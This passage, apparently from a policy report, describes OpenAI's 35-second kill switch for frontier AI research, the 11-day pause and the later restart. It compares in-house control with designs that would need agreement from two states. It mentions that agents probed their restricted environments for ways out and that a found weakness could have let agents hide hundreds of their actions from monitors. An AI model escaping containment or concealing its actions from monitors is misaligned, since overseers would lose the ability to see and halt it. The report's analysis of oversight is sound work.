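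Control Room therefore works much like a licence that lasts 35 seconds. States could use the same method with automatic servers. If each of nine servers worked 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, a check that needed eight of them would fail for about 19 minutes a year. Automation could give two states a fast halt without the frequent accidents of design B, although a shared software fault could still stop everything. The chips would also need an enforcing device that the host could not change, whereas OpenAI controls both the service and the software that carries out its instructions.

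Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the system covers OpenAI's research but not its public services, which have separate means of taking a model down. OpenAI also searches continuously for software that runs models without the check, much as states would have to search for uncovered chips. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, a job may keep running after it loses permission, but it gets no more output from the model. Inspectors who looked only for active processes might therefore think the halt had failed. The 35-second figure is OpenAI's own, and Diario TI notes that nobody has independently confirmed it. It also counts only from when the order arrives, so the system would not have shortened the time staff spent deciding in September.

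OpenAI also decided when to start again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, after using teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a Safety Advisory Group can review such decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Both belong to the organisation whose work they would be stopping. Under designs B and C, by contrast, a restart would need the agreement of at least one of the two states that had objected.

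The public learned of the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened. A day earlier two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs.
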